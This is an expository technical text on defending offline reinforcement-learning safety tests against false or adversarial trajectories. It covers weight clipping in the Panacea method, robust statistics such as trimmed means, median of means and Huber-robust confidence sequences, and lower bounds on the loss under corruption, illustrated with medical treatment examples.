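Clipping keeps every record but limits how much each can count, which is gentler than deleting the influential ones. It replaces every importance weight above a cap c with c, so a false trajectory with a weight of a million counts no more than one with a weight of c.

Ozisik and Thomas use clipping in their defence, Panacea. The user gives Panacea an upper limit on k, the number of false trajectories, and a tolerance α, the most that those trajectories may raise the lower bound. Panacea computes the cap from these numbers, clips the weights and then runs the usual safety test, without having to identify the false trajectories.

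### From a tolerance to a cap

Without clipping, k false trajectories can raise the lower bound from ordinary importance sampling (IS) and Hoeffding's inequality by at most i*B, where i* is the largest possible weight and

B = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) − √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) ) + k / (n + k).

After clipping, no weight exceeds c. The cap therefore replaces i* both in the average and in Hoeffding's margin, and the largest possible rise becomes cB. Setting this equal to α gives

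c = α / B.

With n = 1,500, k = 50 and δ = 0.05, the two square roots are 0.0316 and 0.0311, and k / (n + k) is 0.0323, so B is about 0.0328. The cap is then about 3.1 for α = 0.1 and 15.3 for α = 0.5.

In a large data set the square roots almost cancel, and B is close to ε, the false share of the data. The rule becomes

c ≈ α / ε.

If 1% of the records are false and the user tolerates a rise of 0.1 in the average, the cap is 10, because false records with a weighted return of 10 each would add 0.1. The approximation already works well for 1,550 records, giving 3.10 instead of 3.05.

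Clipping therefore protects against faults that persist as the data accumulate. If a share ε of the data is false, the unclipped IS estimate can shift by up to εi*, which is very large for long trajectories. Clipping keeps the shift at or below α however large the data set becomes. For a one-off fault, k stays fixed while n grows, so the cap rises until it passes i* and clipping has no effect. In the two-day ward, with k = 50 and α = 0.1, this happens at about 4,500 true patients.

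A reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper asked what would happen if the attacker knew about Panacea. The published answer is that the best attack stays the same, because the lower bound still rises with the weight and the return of a false trajectory. But with the cap, any weight above c does as much harm as i*, so accidents can more easily do the worst possible damage. In the ten-day version of the ward, the attacker's record had a weighted return about 700 times that of an average scrambled record. A cap of 3.05 reduces the ratio to about 4, which makes a worst-case limit much less pessimistic about accidents.

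### Why clipping errs on the safe side

Clipping biases the IS estimate even when no data are corrupted. When returns are never negative, lowering a weight cannot raise the weighted return, so the expected value of the clipped average is at most J(π_e). Any lower bound on that expected value is also a lower bound on J(π_e).

*Double Clipping* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact error for a single decision, and the same calculation works for whole trajectories. Only trajectories whose weight w is above the cap c contribute. Each loses a fraction 1 − c/w of its return, and the error is the sum of these losses, each weighted by how often the new policy would produce that trajectory. In the ward, a cap of 3 affects only patients with two high doses, whose weight is 9. The new policy would give two high doses to nine patients in sixteen, and they score 0.2. Clipping removes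 two-thirds of that score, so the estimate falls by 9/16 × 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.075, from 0.34 to 0.26.

If returns could be negative, clipping the weights could make a harmful policy look better by shrinking its losses. Using Panacea with the AI Clinician would therefore require first rescaling its returns, which ran from −100 to 100, to between 0 and 1.

Lowering an importance-sampling estimate is the safe direction, and it also counters overestimation, the method's more serious problem. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) points out that importance-weighted estimates rarely fall far below the true value, but their upper tails can be very long. A learning method therefore only has to control the upper tail.

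### Earlier uses of truncation

Statisticians capped importance weights long before anyone proposed doing so as a defence against false data. Ionides (2008) introduced truncated importance sampling to make estimates less sensitive to the choice of distribution the samples are drawn from.

Ozisik and Thomas credit the introduction of clipping to reinforcement learning to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of online advertising. Its main method sets excessive weights to zero, whereas Panacea reduces them to the cap. The advertising researchers got consistent results with a cap equal to the fifth-largest weight in the data, although they acknowledge that the theory requires choosing the cap before seeing the data. As a defence, this rule would remove the five largest weights, so if an attacker added six false trajectories with slightly different enormous weights,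 one would keep its full weight.

The closest forerunner is the inequality that Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2015 for high-confidence off-policy evaluation. It caps the weighted returns instead of the weights. Let Yᵢ be the smaller of wᵢgᵢ and c, let Ȳ be the average of these values and V their sample variance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_e) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1) − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ).

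Choosing c involves a trade-off, because a high cap makes the middle term large and a low one reduces the average. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the trajectories to predict which cap will give the highest bound, then compute the bound from the rest. In their mountain-car example, the best cap was around 100. When they instead set the cap at the largest possible weighted return, the lower bound fell from 0.154 to −129,703.

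Thomas and colleagues chose their cap to get a tight bound from clean data, but it also limits the effect of false data. With about 95,000 trajectories left to compute the bound and a cap of 100, each false trajectory can add only about 0.001 to the average. However, an attacker can influence the cap by adding false trajectories to the data used to choose it. Panacea avoids this because its cap for IS depends only on n, k, α and δ.

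### How many false trajectories break the test now

Ozisik and Thomas repeated their experiments with Panacea, adding up to 150 false trajectories to 1,500 true ones. They gave Panacea the exact number of false trajectories each time. The table shows how many false trajectories it took for the average lower bound to reach the old policy's performance, using IS or weighted importance sampling (WIS).

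| Estimator | α | Diabetes | Grid-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS, no clipping | – | 49 | 49 |
| IS | 0.1 | None up to 150 | None up to 150 |
| IS | 0.5 | 59 | 68 |
| IS | 1 | 53 | 55 |
| IS | 5 | 49 | 50 |
| WIS, no clipping | – | 1 | 1 |
| WIS | 0.01 | 65 | None up to 150 |
| WIS | 0.5 | 65 | None up to 150 |
| WIS | 1 | 1 | None up to 150 |

The poster by Ozisik and Thomas swaps the paper's IS figures for α = 0.5, giving 59 for the grid-world and 68 for diabetes. The formula for the lower bound supports the paper's version. With 59 false trajectories, the clipped estimate on clean grid-world data would have to average about 0.736 for the test to fail. The new policy's true performance is 0.728, and clipping can only lower the average.

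At α = 0.5, the improvement over 49 is small. After the attack, the lower bound is

L = ( n / (n + k) ) A_c + c ( k / (n + k) − √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) ) ),

where A_c is the clipped average of the clean data. The cap multiplies the whole bracket, just as i* did without clipping, and the bracket still turns positive at k = 49. Clipping changes what happens next. Without a cap, the bound shoots far above 1 soon after the bracket turns positive. With a cap of about 13, it takes ten more false trajectories in the diabetes simulator to make up the difference of 0.073 between the two policies.

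At α = 0.1, with 150 false trajectories, the cap is about 1.1 and the second term of the formula is about 0.066, less than the performance gap in either simulator. By the same formula, the average bound at this α would stay below the old policy's performance however many false trajectories the attacker added, provided that Panacea was given the correct number.

### A raised bar and an unraised one

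The α-security guarantee applies to a test that accepts the new policy only if the lower bound reaches J(π_b) + α, but in these experiments Ozisik and Thomas compared the bound with J(π_b) itself. The failures at α = 0.5 therefore do not contradict the theorem for IS. The average bound never reached J(π_b) + 0.5.

But raising the bar that far would make the test impossible to pass. The old grid-world policy has a performance of 0.797, so a bar 0.5 higher would be about 1.3, and no policy can do better than 1. The same problem occurs for any α above 0.203 in the grid-world and above 0.782 in the diabetes simulator.

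A user who does not raise the bar gets a weaker guarantee, that the chance of accepting a policy worse than the old one by α or more is at most δ. With IS, an attack can raise the lower bound by at most α. For such a policy to pass the ordinary test on the corrupted data, its lower bound on the clean data must therefore be at least J(π_b) − α, which is no lower than its true performance. The clean-data bound is that high with probability at most δ.

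The policies in the experiments differed by 0.069 in the grid-world and 0.073 in diabetes. Both differences were smaller than even α = 0.1, so the weaker guarantee did not cover them. The test still held at that setting because offsetting Hoeffding's margin took up part of the tolerance available to the false trajectories. A tolerance of 0.05 would have covered both cases, with a cap of about 1.5 for 50 false trajectories.

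### The cap for weighted importance sampling

At α = 0.01, it takes 65 false trajectories to break the diabetes test with WIS and one with IS, because the cap under WIS is so low that the test stops evaluating the new policy.

Ozisik and Thomas's formula for the WIS cap is

c = ( i_min / k ) × ( α − s ) / ( 1 − α + s ),

where i_min is the smallest possible weight and s is the difference between the two square roots in B, about 0.0005 for k = 50. The cap is below i_min whenever α − s is less than k / (k + 1). This threshold is 0.5 for one false trajectory and 0.98 for fifty, so almost any sensible tolerance falls below it. In the two-day ward, where the smallest weight is 1/9, the cap for k = 50 and α = 0.5 is about 0.002.

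When the cap is below every weight, clipping makes all the weights equal, and WIS becomes the plain average of the recorded returns. The old policy produced those returns, so WIS estimates J(π_b) regardless of the new policy.

This explanation makes a prediction that the published results can check. On clean data, the lower bound should average J(π_b) minus the margin. False trajectories with a return of 1 should break the test once

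( k / (n + k) ) ( 1 − J(π_b) ) ≥ √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) ).

For the diabetes simulator, where J(π_b) is 0.218, this gives 62 false trajectories. Ozisik and Thomas found 65, and an average return lower by less than 0.002 would account for the difference. For the grid-world, the formula gives 253, which is more than the 150 they tested, and they found no failure. The diabetes result is 65 at both α = 0.01 and α = 0.5 because lowering the cap makes no difference once it is below every weight.

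At α = 1 and k = 1, the formula gives a cap about 95,000 times the smallest weight. In the diabetes simulator, that cap was evidently high enough for one false trajectory to dominate. The grid-world's weights spanned so many orders of magnitude that the same cap probably still made almost all of them equal.

A test that does not depend on the new policy can satisfy the original guarantee on clean data, but only because it almost never accepts any policy. With 1,500 true patients in the ward, the test accepts a policy only if their average score exceeds its expected value by 0.032. The chance of that is less than one in a million, whether the policy is harmful or excellent. Once the data contain enough false trajectories, the test accepts harmful and excellent policies alike.

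The derivation also contains an error that affects small tolerances. It assumes that the clean data have a total weight of at least i_min, but clipping reduces the clean weights too. When all the weights are equal, k false trajectories hold k / (n + k) of the total, and no cap can reduce that share. Fifty of them can therefore raise the lower bound by up to 0.033, so the formula cannot achieve α = 0.01. In the diabetes simulator, about 83 false trajectories would break the test even if the threshold were raised by 0.01 and k were correct.

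For tolerances above this limit, the cap is much lower than it needs to be. All n clean trajectories have weights of at least i_min, so the weights add up to at least n × i_min. Using this total in the derivation makes the cap n times higher. In the ward, it rises from 0.002 to 3.3 for k = 50 and α = 0.5, so the new policy affects the estimate again. The correction helps little with long trajectories, where i_min can be tiny. It has no effect if the new policy never takes some action that the old one takes, because i_min and the cap are then both zero.

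Even a moderate cap does not make WIS err on the safe side. In the ward, a cap of 3 raises the large-sample WIS estimate of the harmful policy from 0.34 to 0.42, because it reduces the weight of the patients who did worst. As the cap falls, the estimate moves towards 0.69, the value of the doctors' own policy. Lichtenberg and colleagues found a similar effect when they set both an upper and a lower limit on IS weights. As the two limits approach 1, the estimate approaches the old policy's average reward. This bias can reduce the overall error in product recommendation, which was their application, but in a safety test it can hide the difference between the old and new policies that the test is supposed to detect.

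### The price for good policies

Ozisik and Thomas note that a lower cap makes the algorithm more likely to keep the old policy. They did not measure the size of this effect, because both of their new policies were worse than the old ones. One reviewer doubted whether Panacea would remain useful in practice, since the cap shrinks as k grows.

In the ward example, capping the weights can make the test reject a much better policy. Suppose the high dose helps, so that patients score 0.9 after two high doses and 0.2 after two low ones, with the other scores unchanged. The new policy now has a value of 0.69 and the doctors' habit 0.34. With 1,500 true patients and no clipping, the IS test typically gives a lower bound of 0.40 and accepts the new policy. If the user allows for 50 false records and sets α = 0.1, the cap of 3.05 reduces the average weighted score to 0.35 and the lower bound to 0.26.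 Because this bound is below 0.34, the test rejects the new policy even without a raised threshold, although the policy would double the patients' average score.

More data solve this problem if the number of false records stays at 50, because the cap rises. If the false share stays at 3.2%, more data don't solve it, because the clipped average never gets above about 0.36 and the raised bar is 0.44.

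The loss from capping is worse when treatment is longer. If every patient fully recovers under the new policy in a ten-day treatment, the policy's true value is 1. But most of the evidence for it comes from rare patients with large weights, and a cap of 3.05 reduces the average weighted return to 0.14. Subtracting the margin leaves a lower bound of about 0.04, so the test would reject this perfect policy in favour of almost any existing one.

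In the grid-world, very few policies could pass the test, even without the loss from clipping. With k = 50 and α = 0.1, the raised threshold is 0.897 and the margin is about 0.095, so the clipped average would have to reach 0.99. The test is easier to pass in the diabetes simulator, because the old policy's performance is only 0.218 and the clipped average would need to reach about 0.41.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) calls clipping the standard response to large weights and tests it on choosing which people should receive a limited resource. Caps of 5, 10 and 50 left the typical error unchanged, even when some weights reached 50. The paper still recommends clipping where weights have no built-in limit, but warns that it cannot make up for a lack of similar decisions in the records. A safety test on corrupted data may need a cap anyway, but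 the cap will not make the test better at detecting improvements.

### Knowing how many records are false

Panacea's guarantee depends on the upper limit for k, and another reviewer's main concern was that expecting users to know this limit may be unrealistic. Ozisik and Thomas suggest basing the limit on the known error rates of the software that processes the data, such as programs that read text or images.

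An error rate gives the expected number of false records, but the actual number may be higher. If each of 1,550 records has an independent 3% chance of being false, the expected number is about 47, but a limit that holds with 95% probability is about 58. The remaining 5% adds to the chance of accepting a bad policy, so a test with δ = 0.05 would have a total error limit of 10%. Faults that affect many records together require a much higher limit. Only false trajectories in the test set count toward the limit. A user who knows only the number in the full data set can stay safe by assuming that all of them are in the test set.

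Setting the limit too low weakens the protection gradually. In the diabetes simulator, a user who expected 50 false trajectories and set α = 0.1 would get a fixed cap of 3.05. By the formula for the lower bound, breaking the unraised test would then take at least 92 false trajectories. In the original ward, where the high dose is harmful, the same cap increases the number of false records needed from 117 to about 340.

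Setting the limit on false records very high blocks every new policy. If errors occur independently in 1% of steps, about 17% of full-length sepsis records contain at least one. If all of these records are treated as potentially false and α = 0.1, the cap is about 0.6. The IS estimate then cannot exceed about 0.6, even if every patient survives. The AI Clinician's designers valued the doctors' policy at about 0.78 on the scale from 0 to 1, so no new policy could pass.

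### Choosing a tolerance

Ozisik and Thomas acknowledge that a meaningful value of α may be hard to choose, and suggest considering the difference between good and bad policies in the application. For the test with an unraised bar, α is the size of a loss that the user is willing to leave unprotected against. If the sepsis study's returns ran from 0 to 1, a death would count as 0 and survival as 1, apart from discounting. An α of 0.1 could then mean missing a policy that caused almost ten additional deaths per hundred patients. An α of 0.01 would be easier to defend medically, but with 1% of the records false it gives a cap of 1, so rare treatments would count no more than common ones.

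Raising the threshold removes this unprotected loss, but a new policy must then show an improvement larger than α. With α = 0.1, a treatment that saves five more patients in a hundred would fail the test, however much data supported it.

### Attacks on the choice of candidate

A reviewer found it odd that the analysis left out attacks on how the algorithm chooses the new policy. Ozisik and Thomas reply that such attacks can make the algorithm propose bad policies more often, but the safety violation comes mainly from the test.

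The reply is sound for IS if the bar is raised and the limit on k is correct. If the test has at most a 5% chance of accepting any particular bad policy, a separate attack on the training set cannot increase that chance. If the bar is not raised, the choice of candidate matters more, because an attacker who can influence the search could steer it towards policies that are worse than the old one by slightly less than α, and Panacea does not guarantee that these will be rejected. The experiments do not show how easily an attacker could do this, because Ozisik and Thomas picked their policies at random and added false trajectories only to the test data.

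## A confidence bound that allows for a known share of bad data

In Panacea, the user chooses a tolerance, which determines the cap. If at most a fraction ε of the records is false, a designer can instead look for the cap that rejects the fewest good policies. Finding that cap also shows how large an improvement must be before any safety test can confirm it.

The tools come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong.

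### Huber's model and the breakdown point

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a simple model of contamination. Each record comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, so the data follow

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

Q can be any distribution, but the model is still milder than the replacement model because false records appear at random and no adversary chooses which true records to overwrite.

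The *breakdown point* of an estimate is the smallest share of false records that can move it arbitrarily far. It is one half for the median but zero for the plain average, since a single value can push the average towards infinity, as *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) points out.

IS and WIS estimates have upper limits, so they never break down in the strict sense, but those limits did not protect the safety tests in the grid-world.

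### Trimmed means and medians of means

A trimmed mean leaves out the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Suppose ten patients in the two-day ward have weighted returns of 0.1 (five patients), 0.4 (two), 0.5 (two) and 1.8 (one). The new policy's true value is 0.34. An adversary replaces some of the 0.1 records with fabricated ones that have weighted returns of 9, and the trimmed mean drops one value from each end.

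| False records | Plain average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 2.19 | 1.60 |

Trimming one value from each end protects against one false record but not two. In *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) remove εN + ln(4/δ) values from each end, rounding the second term up. For 1,500 records, ε = 1% and δ = 0.05, this removes 20 values from each end. They prove that the error is within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve, even against an adversary who sees the data before corrupting it.

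Weighted returns include many small values and a few large ones. If the high dose helps, the one in sixteen patients who receive it twice account for about three quarters of the new policy's value. Dropping large values therefore makes the estimate too low, which is the safe direction for an error in a safety test, while dropping small values makes it too high.

The median of means, another classic method, splits the records into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives a short proof that it works on clean data. The average of a block of m records lies within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4, where σ is the standard deviation. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half the blocks do. With B blocks, the chance of this is at most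 e^(−B/8), so 24 blocks keep it below 5%.

A false record can spoil only the block it falls in, so 15 false records among 1,500 spoil at most 15 blocks, which is a minority if there are at least 31. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) proves that the estimator's error then has the smallest possible order for data with finite variance, if at most 40% of the records are false.

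Rare, large values are a problem here too. If one record in 100 has a weighted return of 20 and the others have 0, the true mean is 0.2. With 31 blocks of 48 records, about 62% of the blocks contain only zeros, so the median of means is usually 0.

### Building the test

Capping large values is safer than trimming both ends, and it leads to a simple test. Let N be the number of records in the test set, false ones included. Before looking at them, the designer fixes a cap c. The test then replaces every weighted return above c with c and computes the average, Ȳ. (Capping the weighted returns instead of the weights, as Thomas and colleagues did in 2015, keeps the algebra short.)

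As with clipped weights, the expected value of the capped true returns is at most J(π_e). If all the records were true, Hoeffding's inequality would require a margin of cs, where

s = √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ).

Replacing one record can raise its capped value by at most c. An adversary who replaces a share ε of the records can therefore raise the average by at most εc. Subtracting both amounts gives

L = Ȳ − cs − εc.

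J(π_e) is at least L with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the false records contain. The same formula is valid if the adversary adds records or if the records follow Huber's model.

The margin cs shrinks as data accumulate, but the deduction εc does not. An uncorrected test fails on large data sets because it lacks this deduction. Subtracting εc has the same effect as raising Panacea's threshold by α = εc.

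The guarantee holds for any cap chosen without looking at the test set. A bad choice makes the test reject more good policies but never makes it unsafe. The designer can use the training set to choose the cap. An attacker who has corrupted that set can push the cap up or down, but the deduction changes with the cap.

### Choosing the cap

A low cap throws away evidence for the new policy, and a high cap requires a large margin and a large deduction. Let M be the mean square of the true weighted returns. Since (x − 2c)² is never negative, x − c is at most x²/4c for any weighted return x, so capping lowers the average by at most M/4c. If the records happen to be true, L then lies below J(π_e), on average, by at most

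M/4c + c(ε + s).

This total is smallest when its two parts are equal, which happens at c = ½√( M / (ε + s) ). The loss is then at most

√( M(ε + s) ).

The table gives this limit for M = 4 and δ = 0.05. The figures are calculations from the formula, not experimental results.

| Records (N) | Best cap at ε = 1% | Loss at ε = 1% | Loss at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 4.9 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 15,000 | 7.1 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
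| 100,000 | 8.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0.20 | 0 |

The possibility of false data adds little to the loss with 1,500 records, when most of the loss comes from bad luck, but it accounts for most of the loss with a million. The loss never falls below √(Mε), which is 0.2 here. If a return of 1 means survival and 0 means death, a new treatment policy might have to save 20 more patients in every 100 before the test would reliably accept it.

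The designer has to guess M, but a rough guess is enough. If the guess is four times the true value, the cap is twice as high as it should be, and the limit on the loss rises by only a quarter.

The limit is for the worst distribution with a given M, so a particular policy may do better. In the version of the ward where the high dose helps, M is about 4.2, but no weight exceeds 9, so the designer can set the cap at 9 without reducing any weight. With 100,000 patients and ε = 1%, the margin and deduction total 0.12. The lower bound is typically 0.56, well above the doctors' 0.34, so the test accepts the new policy. With ε = 3.2% and enough data, the lower bound would still approach 0.40. At that share, Panacea with α = 0.1 rejected the same policy because its cap was lower.

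### Longer treatments

M grows with the number of decisions. Suppose doctors give a drug at 30% of steps and the new policy would give it at 50%. The mean square of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is then about 1.2 per step. If the policies ignore the patient's state, the mean squares multiply, which gives 1.2¹⁸, or about 27, for an 18-step sepsis record. M is close to that figure if nearly all patients do well.

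| Steps | M | Floor on the loss at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 27 | 0.52 |
| 26 | 114 | 1.07 |

These figures are also calculations. At 18 steps, the floor is about half the scale, even for a fairly modest change in treatment. The clinicians' policy in the AI Clinician study was worth about 0.78 on this scale, so even a perfect policy could improve on it by only 0.22. The floor at 18 steps would fall to 0.1 only if no more than about one trajectory in 2,700 were false.

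The effective sample size gives a quick estimate of the floor. When returns are close to 1, M is roughly the number of records divided by the effective sample size. An effective sample size of 10% of the data, the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, gives an M of 10 and a floor of 0.32 at ε = 1%. In the stroke study, the effective sample size was 0.21% of the data, so M would be about 480. Allowing for one false record among the 44,894 patients would then give a floor of about 0.1.

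### Why no other test avoids the loss

No method can get below √(Mε) in general, and an example shows why. Doctors give a drug to one patient in 20, and a new policy would give it to everyone. Treated patients have a weight of 20 and the others a weight of 0.

Suppose first that a fifth of the treated patients recover fully and the rest die. The new policy's value is 0.2. One record in 100 has a weighted return of 20 and the others have 0, so M is 4.

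Now suppose that every treated patient dies, so the new policy's value is 0, but someone has changed the outcome from death to recovery in 1% of all records, choosing only treated patients. The data look exactly the same as before. A valid test must almost always give a lower bound of 0 or less here, so it must also do so in the first case, where the true value is 0.2. The loss of 0.2 equals √(Mε), and collecting more data cannot reduce it.

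The example depends on what the adversary can change. If the adversary could only add false records, about 6% of patients would appear to have received the drug instead of 5%. Someone who knew how often the doctors prescribe the drug could detect the excess with a statistical test.

Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, use the same technique to prove a general result. They take two distributions whose means differ by σ√ε and show that contamination can make one look like the other. An interval valid for every distribution with standard deviation up to σ must therefore sometimes be at least σ√ε wide, regardless of the sample size. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, derive a bound of the same order with a different argument, in which an adversary lowers the largest true values to a common limit. The altered data are then indistinguishable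 from data drawn from a distribution that has no larger values.

The floor is lower when extreme values are rarer. De Juan and Mazuelas list its known orders: √ε for finite variance, ε√ln(1/ε) for tails about as thin as those of the normal distribution, and ε for the normal distribution itself. Ignoring constant factors, these are 0.1, 0.02 and 0.01 standard deviations at ε = 1%.

When the data have a fixed range, the floor is at most ε times that range. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) proves that an error of order ε is also unavoidable for yes-or-no outcomes. A safety test can use the limit based on the range or the one based on M, whichever is smaller. In the ward, with weights up to 9, the limit based on the range is 0.09 and the one based on M is 0.20. In a long treatment, the largest weight is so enormous that only the limit based on M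 is useful.

### Constants, and checking as data arrive

A method with an error of the right order can still produce a useless interval. The estimator in Lugosi and Mendelson's paper on robust estimation uses half the data to set a lower and an upper limit, then moves any value in the other half that falls outside those limits to the nearer one. With 1,500 records, ε = 1% and δ = 0.05, this clips the lowest 15% and the highest 15% of values.

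Wang and Ramdas calculate that an interval based on this analysis would be at least 96√2 σ√ε wide in their setting. For σ = 2 and ε = 1%, that is about 27, for a quantity between 0 and 1. They prove that their own interval is at most 28σ√ε wide, or 5.6 in this example, and it was much narrower in their simulations. The test with a single cap has a smaller loss partly because it needs only a lower limit and relies on weighted returns never being negative.

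Another advantage of Wang and Ramdas's method is that the chance of ever ruling out the true mean, at any point in an endless stream of data, is at most δ. For each candidate value of the mean, they turn every record into a factor between ½ and 2, depending on how far the record lies above or below the candidate. A share ε of false records can raise the average factor by at most 1.5ε, so they divide each factor by an allowance for this. They multiply the results together as records arrive and rule out the candidate if the product ever becomes too large.

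The result is a *confidence sequence*, an interval that remains valid however often someone checks it. A hospital could check a proposed policy after every patient and stop as soon as the evidence was sufficient. With Hoeffding's inequality, each extra check adds to the risk of wrongly accepting a policy. The guarantee covers repeated checks of one policy, not a search through many. The user still has to supply upper limits for ε and σ.

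### When nobody knows the share

The guarantee requires only an upper limit on ε. If a user allows for 5% and only 0.1% of the records are false, the test is still valid, but it deducts fifty times more than necessary. It would be better to learn the share from the data and deduct only that.

Cho and colleagues give an example of why this fails. Suppose 10% of patients in a large data set are recorded as having recovered. The treatment may work for one patient in ten, or it may never work and 10% of the records are false. If the user cannot rule out the second explanation, a valid interval must contain both 0 and 0.1, no matter how many records there are.

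The problem disappears if the records show no recoveries. In Huber's model, false records can add recoveries but not erase them, so the true rate must be close to zero. With 1,500 such records and δ = 0.05, an interval from 0 to 0.01 is valid even if the user knows only that fewer than half the records are false.

Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, worked out the cost of not knowing ε for normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1. If ε is known, the shortest valid interval for the mean has a width of order

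1/√n + ε,

where n is the number of records, including false ones. If the user knows only that ε is at most 5%, the width is of order

1/√(ln n) + 1/√(ln(1/ε)).

They prove that no valid interval has a width of smaller order and construct one that achieves this order. With 10,000 records that are all true, and ignoring constant factors, the width is 0.01 if the user knows they are all true and 0.33 if the user does not. Halving the width in the second case requires raising the number of records to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

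The reason is that the values that would reveal the false records are far out in the tail, where even a large sample contains hardly any. Suppose the true mean is slightly above 0, and false records are added to make it look like 0. They can fill in values where the true records have too few for a mean of 0, but they cannot remove values far out on the right, where the true records have too many.

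Even this clue is missing when the distribution has heavier tails. Luo and Gao prove that for the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off more slowly than the normal distribution's, the interval's width never shrinks to zero, even with unlimited true records. The same is true for normal data if the adversary can remove records as well as add them. In these cases, assuming the largest plausible share of bad records is the best the user can do, up to constant factors.

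A safety test is probably in this position too, since weighted returns often have long tails and hospital errors overwrite true entries. Luo and Gao's theorems do not prove this, because they cover distributions that keep their shape when the mean changes, and the shape of weighted returns changes with the mean.

Later papers study conditions under which not knowing the contaminated share widens the interval less. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) assumes that the wrong items may enter a study but that the instrument measures all items equally well. The width is then of order n^(−1/4) + √ε, apart from logarithmic factors, which gives 0.1 for 10,000 records that are all true. If the size of the measurement error is also unknown, the width is at least of order n^(−1/8), or about 0.32 for the same records. *Confidence Intervals for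 Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) assumes that only the noise around a linear relationship is contaminated, and accurate estimation then remains possible even when the contaminated share is close to 1. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) constructs intervals for data with missing values when the amount of contamination is unknown.

When a test tracks several quantities, such as survival and side effects, the best possible width is similar to that for a single quantity, but computing a bound that narrow is impractical (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*). For a broad class of algorithms, reaching a width of order 1/√m for d quantities takes data or computation that grows roughly like d to a power proportional to m, so halving the width quadruples the exponent.

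Lowering the upper limit on ε helps much more. Luo and Gao show that, in their setting, the penalty for not knowing ε is roughly proportional to this limit and disappears once the limit falls to 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 records.

The limit has to come from outside the data set, for example from an audit that compares randomly chosen records with the original charts. If 300 records are all correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all records are false. The 5% chance that this conclusion is wrong adds to the test's δ. The 18-step example requires fewer than one false record in 2,700, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 8,000 checks with no errors.

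## Learning a whole policy when a fixed share of the data is corrupted

Corrupted training data can lead a learning algorithm to propose bad policies. A sound safety test can reject those policies, but the algorithm is of little use if it proposes nothing better.

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that some loss of performance is unavoidable when a program learns a policy from data of which a share ε is false. They also designed an algorithm that keeps the loss close to this minimum when the data are varied enough.

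### Counting steps instead of trajectories

Zhang and colleagues apply the replacement model to single steps, each recorded as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If 1% of the steps in a sepsis database are wrong, ε is 1%, even though about 17% of full-length trajectories contain an error.

In exchange, Zhang and colleagues have to assume that the state includes everything that affects what happens next. This is the defining property of a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of a series of decisions. A list of d numbers, called features, describes each combination of state and action. They also assume that the process is linear, which means that the expected reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features. The program is given the features and has to learn the weights.

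In the simplest case, a table has one feature for each combination of state and action, so d is the number of combinations. For the AI Clinician, with 750 states and 25 actions, d would be 18,750.

Loss here means the gap in performance between the learned policy and the best policy. Zhang and colleagues allow an expected reward of up to 1 at each step, so the expected return over H steps can reach H.

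### Coverage

No program can learn about treatments that never appear in its data. *Full coverage* means that the data contain some evidence about every direction in which the features can vary, and the number ξ measures how much. In a table, ξ is the share of records in the rarest combination, so it is at most 1/d.

Hospital data rarely have full coverage, because doctors avoid treatments they think are dangerous. *Single-policy coverage* requires only that the data include what one good policy would do. It is measured by κ. When the states and actions can be listed in a table, κ is the largest ratio of how often that policy would reach a state-action combination to how often the combination appears in the data.

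Suppose doctors give a high dose a quarter of the time, a new policy would give it three quarters of the time, and doses do not affect the patient's later states. Then κ is 3 however long treatment lasts, while the largest importance weight reaches 59,049 after ten days. But if the state had to include every earlier dose, κ would grow as fast as the largest importance weight.

### The loss no algorithm avoids

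Zhang and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a loss of order dHε on some problem, even if the designer chooses how often each combination appears in the data.

In a table with 20 combinations, the rarest has at most 5% of the records. If ε = 1% and the adversary puts all the false records there, they make up at least 20% of that combination's data. For example, the combination could be a rare treatment that earns a reward of 1 a fifth of the time, an average of 0.2 per step, while the best alternative averages 0.1. The adversary can change all the rare treatment's rewards to 0 by altering about 1% of all records, and the data then look exactly as they would if the treatment never worked.

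The program loses 0.1 per step if it chooses the alternative in the case where the rare treatment works, or the rare treatment in the case where that treatment doesn't work. Choosing each half the time loses 0.05 per step in both cases. More data would not reduce the loss, which accumulates over the remaining steps.

The proof shows that any algorithm must fail on one of the two problems at least an eighth of the time, because the data from the two problems are identical with probability at least 1/4. This is weaker than the theorem as worded, which is that no algorithm can beat this rate with probability above 1/4. The difference does not change the rate dHε.

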